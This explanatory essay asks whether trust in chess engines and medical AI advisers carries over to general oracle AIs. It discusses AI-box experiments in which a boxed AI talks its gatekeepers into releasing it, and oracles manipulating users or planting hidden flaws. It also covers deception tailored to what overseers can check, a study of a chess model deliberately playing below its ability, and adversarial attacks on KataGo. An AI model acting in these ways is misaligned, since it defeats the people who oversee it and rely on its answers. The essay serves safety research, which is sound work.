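# Do lessons from chess engines and medical models carry over to a general question-answering AI?

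## What are narrow superhuman advisers and oracles, and why compare them?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is a general AI, possibly far more capable than people, that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea is about twenty years old, and it appeals because people could use such a system and still carry out every action themselves. People have long taken advice from machines that far outperform them in a single field, especially chess, and some researchers have suggested studying these cases for evidence of how life with an oracle would go.

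A club player reviewing one of her games gives a position to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, and asks for the best move. It returns a knight sacrifice she would never have considered. She may not understand the move, but she can test it in several ways. She can try the replies that worry her and see how the program responds, or give the same position to a different engine. If six or fewer pieces are left, she can look up the answer in a database of perfect play. And if she tries the idea in her next game, that game will end in a win, a loss or a draw within a few hours.

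Suppose a finance minister asks a general AI how to bring down youth unemployment. The AI recommends halving payroll taxes for workers under 25 and phasing the cut out over six years, and it forecasts a four-point fall. The minister's staff can check the arithmetic, read the studies behind the plan and ask a lawyer whether it is legal. They can't check the forecast, because the country will either adopt the policy or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. Over six years, a recession or a change of government will also make the policy's effect hard to isolate. Employers who hear of the plan may put off hiring until the tax cut arrives, so the advice itself could affect youth unemployment. And if the staff suspect that the AI has some aim of its own, they are looking for a flaw it chose because they would miss it, rather than an honest mistake.

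### Some terms

A narrow adviser is a system that gives advice in one bounded field. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. Its examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that reads mammograms is also narrow, although its margin over a good radiologist is much smaller than Stockfish's margin over a grandmaster.

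Morris and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing AI systems with people that gives "superhuman" a rough definition. As *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises it, a system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, expert if it outperforms more than 90%, virtuoso if more than 99%, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Stockfish, AlphaFold and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero on the top level of its version of the scale. The placements are a bit loose, since AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, is superhuman in one of these papers and virtuoso in the other. The scale's second axis, breadth, matters more here. AlphaGo is narrow because it can only play Go.

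The advisee is whoever receives the advice and decides whether to follow it. That can be a person or another program.

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the adviser, against which someone can score the advice. It is unusually well defined in chess. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) explains that every position has a definite value for White under best play by both sides, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In principle, one could find this value by working backwards from all the positions that end the game. No computer can do that for the whole of chess, so outside the endgame tables players rely on who wins the games instead. Ground truth is harder to get for proteins, because measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory may take months. The unemployment rate under a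 policy that nobody adopted can't be measured at all.

A lesson transfers if it is true of both narrow advisers and oracles. This differs from the machine-learning sense of "transfer", in which a model carries a skill from one task to another. For example, the rule that you should judge an adviser by its results, whether or not you can follow its reasoning, works well for Stockfish. Whether it transfers depends on whether anyone can score an oracle's results.

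### Where the oracle idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have coined the name "oracle AI"; the entry *Oracle AI* on the LessWrong wiki (2024) credits him with it. People were already debating the idea on a mailing list in December 2005, when Bostrom gave the basic case for it in *Re: Passive AI* (2005). The main alternative at the time was an AI that would remake the world according to what humanity would want on reflection. Nobody knew how to specify that goal, and answering questions looked easier to specify. He sketched the instruction roughly as follows: find the most accurate answer you can within five seconds, using these circuits and these sources of information, and print it on ten pages. People could ask such a machine for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI, and learn what would probably happen before doing anything irreversible. Bostrom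 said that even calling this his preferred option might be too strong.

Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, who agreed that an oracle looked much easier to build than the alternatives but pointed out that if you ask it for a plan and carry the plan out, you let it optimise reality "using you as intermediary". Wilson also thought it naive to make an oracle publicly available, since sooner or later some fool would ask it how to build a self-improving AI for private ends. Bostrom reasonably replied that somebody has to control the first general AI whatever its design, and that a person unwise enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably otherwise have built the dangerous AI directly. But this doesn't address Wilson's point about the intermediary, which applies to wise askers as well.

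Three years later Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, attacked the assumption that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals. He argued that accurate answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs. To find them, a system has to decide what information to gather and which problem-solving strategies to use, and that already amounts to powerful optimisation. He also doubted that sealing the machine in a box and letting it only talk would make it safe, because "human beings are not secure systems". A commenter on the post remarked that an oracle's advice is an obvious actuator, meaning a part of a machine that moves something in the world.

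*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the standard academic treatment. It defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", reviews methods for controlling one, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), shows how an oracle could be both safer and still dangerous. Removing the machine's manipulators and any access to a factory closes many escape routes. Simple precautions work especially well, since an AI might hack a sophisticated lock but can't break through a wall without limbs. Armstrong also extends Bostrom's point about specification. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts by itself, but they could all agree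 that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

A boxed oracle can still influence people by talking to them. Armstrong cites role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who stood to gain ten dollars by keeping him in. He persuaded three out of five to let him out. Five informal games are weak evidence about machines, but they do suggest that human gatekeepers are a weaker safeguard than they seem. An oracle could also hand over a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared switch it off. Limiting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow an attempt at persuasion, but the answers could still push human development in some chosen direction.

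Armstrong still calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI. That seems right if one compares the same AI inside and outside the box and holds everything else fixed. It's less clear once people behave differently because they believe the box works. Bostrom was more guarded in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which compares the oracle with the "genie", an AI that carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims by itself. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter, says Bostrom held that each type could more or less emulate the others, and that how they rank on safety is less obvious than it may seem.

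### Why anyone would look to chess

Bostrom points out in his book that narrow superhuman oracles already exist, such as pocket calculators. A reader of Grace's summary responded by proposing to study the failures of present-day analogues, including search engines and decision-support systems. The reader conceded that such evidence would be merely inductive and would ignore the qualitative leap to superintelligence, but reasonably thought it might be better than nothing.

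The argument for making the comparison anyway is that narrow advisers are the only advisers far above human level with which people have long experience. Chess has the longest and best-documented record. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. The programs kept improving, and professional players began using them to prepare for human opponents. In 2017, AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, beat the chess program Stockfish in a hundred-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Its style struck many players as alien. Miller and colleagues think this strangeness makes AlphaZero a better model of a general AI than a more humanlike program would be, because it discourages people from attributing a human mind to the machine. They add that the effect will fade as players pick up its ideas. They propose training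 chess advisers, some of them to make the player lose, and studying how people and programs cope. These experiments would be practice for using AI oracles, an approach they consider only moderately promising and think would at best probably work for a short time.

People trust calculators partly because anyone can do the sum another way. If advisers generally win trust in fields where people can check their answers, then the evidence from trusted advisers comes mostly from the easy cases, and we may learn very little from it about what people should do when they can't check.

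### Where an oracle might differ

The minister's staff ran into three difficulties that the chess player did not have. One was a lack of ground truth. A chess engine has a track record, a scored performance on past cases, because each game ends with a known result. An oracle could build a track record on questions whose answers people eventually learn. Extending that record to questions whose answers they never learn would take a further argument, and those may well be the questions for which they most want an oracle.

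An oracle's answers can also change the world they describe. Stockfish's evaluation of a position doesn't alter the position, but a widely believed forecast of a bank run can start one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this among the basic problems with the idea of oracle predictions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a more serious version, in which the oracle has a reason to influence the world. Even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to force the future to be more predictable, and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. One attempted remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

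The last of the three is strategic deception, which means misleading someone to achieve a goal, with the lie fitted to what that person knows and can check. Ordinary chess engines make mistakes, but they don't choose to make them where the player is least likely to notice, so a sample of an engine's past advice is a fair guide to the rest. Such a sample can mislead when the adviser is deceptive, because its advice may be excellent wherever it expects to be checked.

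Breadth of subject tends to make all three difficulties worse. AlphaGo's record at Go covers everything it does, whereas a general model's good record in organic chemistry may be little evidence of how well it handles monetary policy. A system that advises on taxes, medicine and elections has many more ways to change what it describes. Tailoring a lie to a person also takes knowledge of people, which Stockfish lacks and a general model has plenty of. But narrow systems can have these difficulties too. A bad score from a credit-scoring model can raise a borrower's interest rate, which makes the predicted default more likely. The history of a narrow adviser with one of these difficulties is better evidence about oracles than the history of chess engines.

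### Oracles and agents in late 2026

In 2014 a machine that could answer questions in every field was hypothetical. By late 2026 general models do this daily, and they outperform experts in some fields, including mathematics and programming. They are mostly not oracles, because companies also run them as agents that write and execute code, search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a clear trend from single-task systems towards general and flexible ones, and *From AGI to ASI* finds strong economic and practical pressure to take humans out of the loop. Anyone who wants a pure oracle today has to build one deliberately and keep other people from connecting it to tools.

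The best-known attempt is Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a machine that uses those theories to answer questions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the design as a bet that putting growing capability into explanation and well-calibrated uncertainty will leave less room for the deception and power-seeking that people fear from agents. The training data would also separate claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, but whether the product is safe remains an open question.

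In this design the advisee is often a program. An agent might propose to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer compares the estimates with preset safety thresholds before allowing the installation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains that goals and actions sit in explicit code that people can audit, or in human procedures, while the predictor only predicts. The whole system can therefore still search databases and gather information. But if developers train the predictor on feedback from what happens after it answers, they bring back the pressure towards steering the world that the design is meant to exclude.

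People disagree about whether even a perfectly built predictor would count as passive. *From AGI to ASI* describes a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as already an agent, whose actions are text. Wilson told the mailing list something similar in 2005.

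## Why can players trust a chess engine they do not understand?

The club player can't explain why Stockfish's knight sacrifice works, and a grandmaster might not be able to either. The player still has good reason to take the move seriously, because Stockfish has a track record.

### How results become trust

Several features of chess and its engines make that record strong evidence. The rules stay fixed, so past games are evidence about future ones. Results come quickly, and nobody disputes them. There are also a great many games: Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, puts Chess.com's membership at about 200 million, and Lichess, another chess site, adds roughly 100 million games to its public database every month. Finally, Stockfish evaluates a position the same way for a champion and a beginner, and nothing in its design rewards it for the player's success or failure.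 Researchers can train chess advisers to mislead, but they have to do so deliberately.

Chess players condense all these results into Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, her expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. With equal ratings, E is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, which leaves the weaker player one point in every hundred games. After each game the system adjusts both ratings, so that a player who scores more than E gains points. To calculate a rating, nobody needs to know how the player chooses moves.

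In Keren's experiments, Stockfish's top setting has a rating of 3190, while 1500 corresponds to a person past the beginner stage. For that gap, the rating formula predicts that the person would score about one point in 17,000 games. This is an extrapolation, but it explains why a club player has little reason to overrule the engine on her own judgement.

A rating measures how well an engine plays whole games against ordinary opponents. A club player takes only a move or two from the engine and plays the rest herself. Her next position also may not resemble those in the games that produced the rating.

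### What a few engine moves are worth

Keren measured how much a cheat gains from a few engine moves, which also measures the value of occasional advice. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other. A third copy, set to 3190, monitored the game and could choose White's move a fixed number of times. Without help, White averaged about 0.51, slightly over half because White moves first. Each score below is an average over a million games.

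| Moves of help allowed | Random moments | Fixed threshold | Look-ahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not reported |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not reported |
| 5 | 0.585 | not reported | not reported |

Under the threshold rule, the helper compared White's expected score after its own move with the expected score after the moves a player rated 1500 would probably make, and it intervened when the difference reached a set threshold. When the helper could give only one move, the best threshold was about 0.2 points. Under the look-ahead rule, the helper intervened only if the gain available now was at least as large as the best gain it could expect by waiting.

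By the Elo formula, a player about 150 points stronger than the opponent should score 0.705, and one about 265 points stronger should score 0.822. One well-timed move from the helper helped more than five at random moments, presumably because the weak player's own choice is good enough most of the time. In this experiment the helper decided when to speak up, but a player who must decide for herself when to consult an engine will miss the moments when she doesn't realise anything is wrong.

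No human played in these games. To estimate how people would do, Keren measured how well Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 converted an advantage into points. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine set to 1500 averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Across all the positions compared, the humans' shortfall averaged about 0.08, so Keren lowers the estimate for one well-chosen move from 0.71 to 0.63. Even 0.63 may be too high, because the shortfall grows with the advantage, and a well-timed intervention tends to produce a large advantage.

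These gains also do not show that a person and an engine make a good team, because the engine would do better alone. Rated 3190, it would score almost 1 against the same opponent. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), which maps 84 groups of chess studies, points out that better human performance with AI does not establish synergy, in which the pair does better than either member alone.

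### When the best move is bad advice

People convert advantages poorly partly because an engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will play well afterwards. Suppose the knight sacrifice is worth two pawns, provided that the club player then finds four quiet moves in a row. If she misses the second one, she is a knight down. A duller move that keeps a small edge might well earn her more points. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint about AlphaZero, describes how grandmasters sometimes prefer a "safer" move, one that leaves less room for a later mistake, even if it is slightly worse. AlphaZero's training gave it no such reason to avoid complications.

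Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to measure how often this problem arises. In his model, the chance that a player picks the best move over the second best is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the difference in value between the two moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably detect. He set Δ₀ at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Take a line of eight half-moves, four by each side, in which the best move is always half a pawn better than the next. A beginner has a 62% chance of finding each move and therefore only about a 2% chance of finding all eight. An expert finds each one with a probability above 99% and the whole line about 95% of the time.

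Barthelemy converts these probabilities into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and treats four bits (16 equally likely outcomes) as roughly the most a person can manage. The beginner in this example faces about 5.5 bits. Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, the engine's recommended lines averaged between six and seven bits throughout the game. For experts, they started at around four bits and became easier in the middlegame, though nearly level positions remained hard. About 64% of all positions were within one pawn of level. He concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people.

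His beginners and experts are settings in a formula, and he didn't test any players. The entropy also gives every missed best move the same weight, although a difference of a twentieth of a pawn hardly matters. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much trouble experts have in level positions. The general point seems right, though, since Keren's figures from real human games fit it.

An adviser could avoid some of this trouble if it could predict how the player would continue. Since 2020, the Maia project has trained networks to predict the move a human would play rather than find the best one. Its 2024 model, Maia-2, takes both players' ratings as inputs, grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. In principle, an engine could use such a model to recommend the move that works best for a player rated 1500 who must play the next ten moves without help.

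Maia-2 has since proved useful for studying track records too. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, in the model's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever the rating setting. Retraining only the model's last layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. So most of what the model needed for good play was present while it was playing badly. A score measures what a system did under the test's conditions, and may be a poor guide to what it could do under others.

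### Can players learn what the engine has learned?

A player who understood an engine's ideas could rely less on its track record and keep playing sensibly after its advice stopped. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the AlphaZero preprint, tested whether top players could learn such ideas.

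AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred in a position with lines it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity along each. They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights on that activity, which they found by solving this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

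z⁺ and z⁻ are the activity on the preferred and rejected lines. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present on the preferred line as on the rejected one throughout. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, keeps most weights at zero, which removes irrelevant detail. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

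Many of the resulting vectors captured familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each vector could be taught. They gathered positions that fitted the vector and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They then trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. Next, they tested for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct a vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

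Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for the same puzzles, and solved new ones based on the same concepts. They got no verbal explanations. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and two of four afterwards.

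All four improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, results rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the lessons had done nothing and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

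Schut and colleagues sensibly call this a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. The lesson may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Finally, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. They could mark a world-class player wrong only because they already trusted AlphaZero based on its results, so the attempt to replace trust with understanding still depended on its track record.

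### Positions chosen to expose a flaw

The best evidence of how such a record can fail comes from the game of Go. KataGo, a public Go program far stronger than any human, had been available since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs practiced and analyzed games with it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

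The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and a simple added rule stopped it. The second got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a clearly superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

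The attacker was bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. Yet a 97% score against KataGo would give it an Elo rating about 600 points above KataGo's and far above any human's. Ratings place all players on a single scale of strength, so they can't describe a circle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

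As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Under a standard statistical rule, a system that has never failed in n trials probably has a failure rate below 3/n, provided that future trials come from the same source. Three million games without a failure would therefore suggest a failure rate below one in a million against similar opponents. That estimate would not apply to the attacker, which deliberately built rings that ordinary opponents almost never built.

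Repairs proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, and the updated program defended well against the original attacker. A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat an earlier update with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit.
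- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training against attackers that kept adapting. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.
- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design was to blame. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted ring attack.

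The defences made attacks require more computation, and protecting a program against any one known attack took little. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But a person can explain to a novice how to avoid losing the ring, while as of June 2024 training on many examples had not taught KataGo to do so in general.

These experiments used Go programs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually vulnerable. Even if chess engines had similar flaws, they would matter little to the club player, because her positions come from ordinary games. The risk would be greater if her opponent knew which engine she used and could steer the game towards positions it misjudges.

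### When this kind of trust is reasonable

The club player's trust therefore depends on her circumstances as well as on Stockfish's strength. She needs results that don't depend on the engine's own evaluations, and the rules of chess provide them. She also needs new positions to resemble the old ones, which is likely if nobody chooses them to fool the engine. Finally, the engine's mistakes must not depend on whether she will check its moves.

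A player also needs to be able to use the engine's advice. When she is studying at home, she can ask again after every move, so it matters less if she couldn't have found the next moves herself. In a tournament she has to play on alone, and a simpler move may serve her better. An engine can also be tested without finishing a game, for example by checking whether its evaluations of related positions are consistent. If the advice still turns out to be bad, she loses a game and can start another.

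## What have medical models shown about relying on an adviser?

Some of the largest trials of experts working with a machine adviser come from medicine, and the feedback in them was slow and patchy. A chess player knows within a few hours how a game ended, but a radiologist who sees nothing wrong on a woman's mammogram usually hears no more about her. If she did have cancer, she might find a lump 18 months later, or the next screening might catch it.

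### How doctors find out who was right

When a scan looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman and a pathologist examines a tissue sample, so doctors find out fairly quickly whether she has cancer. When a scan looks clear, the main evidence comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Radiologists missed some of these, while others grew after the scan or were present but didn't show up on it.

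To tell these apart, somebody has to look at the old scan again. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read 119 Swiss scans that had preceded interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37. So the opinion of other radiologists serves as the ground truth about whether a radiologist missed something.

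If a surgeon removes a small early tumour, nobody will learn whether it would have harmed the patient. If it wouldn't have, doctors call the case overdiagnosis. A finance minister can't learn what a rejected policy would have done either, but medical researchers can partly overcome this problem by randomly dividing 100,000 patients into two groups and comparing them.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

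Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but it hid the marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the scan themselves. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Besides advising the radiologists, the program determined how many of them read each scan.

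| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Those results came out in early 2025. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, in the Lancet in January 2026, nearly five years after the first scan.

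Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening caught. In the AI group, screening caught 338 cancers and missed 82, a sensitivity of 80.5%. This figure was higher than in the other group mostly because screening found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. If the two groups began with similar numbers of cancers, most of the extra ones would not have surfaced during the follow-up period. Some were probably slow cancers caught a round early, which may well help the patient. Others may have been overdiagnosed, which also raises sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

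### Why a ratio of 0.88 does not establish a reduction

The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers per woman as the standard group. The trial was designed to test whether clinics could cut the reading work without letting many more cancers through, so this result doesn't show that the AI prevented 12% of interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more.

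The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed because the upper end was below 1.20, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, including no difference.

The interval is wide because interval cancers are rare. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the ratio is roughly

√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.15

Multiplying and dividing 0.88 by e^(1.96 × 0.15), which is about 1.35, gives the published range to within rounding. If AI support made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need to be about five times as large for the interval to exclude 1. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the study "was not powered to show superiority", but lists a reduction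 among its main takeaways.

MASAI is still strong evidence that one radiologist with this program can replace two radiologists for most scans. It is weaker evidence about the value of the radiologist's judgement, because the trial had no group in which the program decided alone. The radiologists did use their judgement a great deal, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans the program put in its top risk category.

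### Pairs that lose to the better partner

An experiment can show whether the person adds anything only if it scores the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 such experiments, with 370 results. The experiments covered medical and non-medical tasks, and the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

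The differences below are given as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second result depended heavily on which partner was better. The pair outperformed both partners when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

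Two tasks from one of the experiments show the reversal. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone, and the pair reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone, and the pair reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind this average, and the tasks were mostly artificial. Using the higher-scoring partner as the standard also sets it slightly too high, since some high scores are partly luck. But trials with doctors have had similar results. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases in a trial that Sánchez reviews. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. A model customised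 for collaboration did help in *From Tool to Teammate*, where clinicians' scores rose by 9.9 points when they got the AI's opinion first and by 6.8 when they got it second. Yet *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the recent trials, notes that physicians working with a model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

### When a veto helps

A person who is free to reject an adviser's answers can do worse than the adviser alone, because they may reject right answers as well as wrong ones. If the adviser is very accurate, most of the answers they could reject are right.

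If an adviser is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the person using it would be right in 800 alone, they will disagree in 230 cases, provided their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser is right in 190 of those cases and the person in 40. If she always keeps her own answer, she gets 800 right, the same as she would without the adviser.

Suppose she is more discerning than that. She defers in half of the 190 cases where she is wrong, and in only a quarter of the 40 where she is right. She then overrides 95 right answers and corrects 30 wrong ones, for a final score of 885. That is much better than the 800 she would have got alone, but much worse than the 950 she would have got by accepting every answer.

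More generally, let a be the adviser's accuracy, f the share of its right answers that she overrules, and c the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. The pair's accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

and the veto helps only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). In the example, f is 10% and c is 60%, so c/f is 6, while a 95% accurate adviser requires 19. The next table keeps her veto the same and changes the adviser.

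| Adviser alone | Adviser with her veto | c/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.0% | 2.3 |
| 85% | 85.5% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 88.5% | 19 |
| 99% | 89.7% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 999 |

The same person improves the weakest adviser's results but worsens those of the strong ones, and the harm grows as the adviser gets stronger. The table probably overstates how well she would do, because the mistakes a 99.9% accurate adviser still makes are likely to be harder to spot.

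*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the study's counts, they would have reached 87.5% by copying CORA every time. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these, and the physicians switched to its answer in 110. The physicians were right in the other 48, and kept their answer in 31. If they had always judged correctly when to switch, they would have reached 94%, which is better than copying CORA every time.

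CORA's citations were meant to help physicians check its answers, but they may have made physicians worse at rejecting wrong ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician thought a citation supported it, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. Without such a citation, the physician kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally, but the difference is large.

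Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that overruling an adviser only when one feels confident isn't safe in general. Their theorem assumes that both partners are calibrated, meaning that when either gives a probability of 90%, the event happens 90% of the time. It covers any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same partner, it does worse than the less accurate partner in some situations.

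A person's confidence may be accurate on average but wrong in the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure of her answer in each of 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. The AI disagrees with her in 12 of the 100, and she is right in three of those, so she is right only 25% of the time in the cases where a veto would matter. The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are. It also allows an exception: a partner who is certain and calibrated can safely overrule the other. A person can therefore safely correct the AI's obvious blunders and defer to it otherwise.

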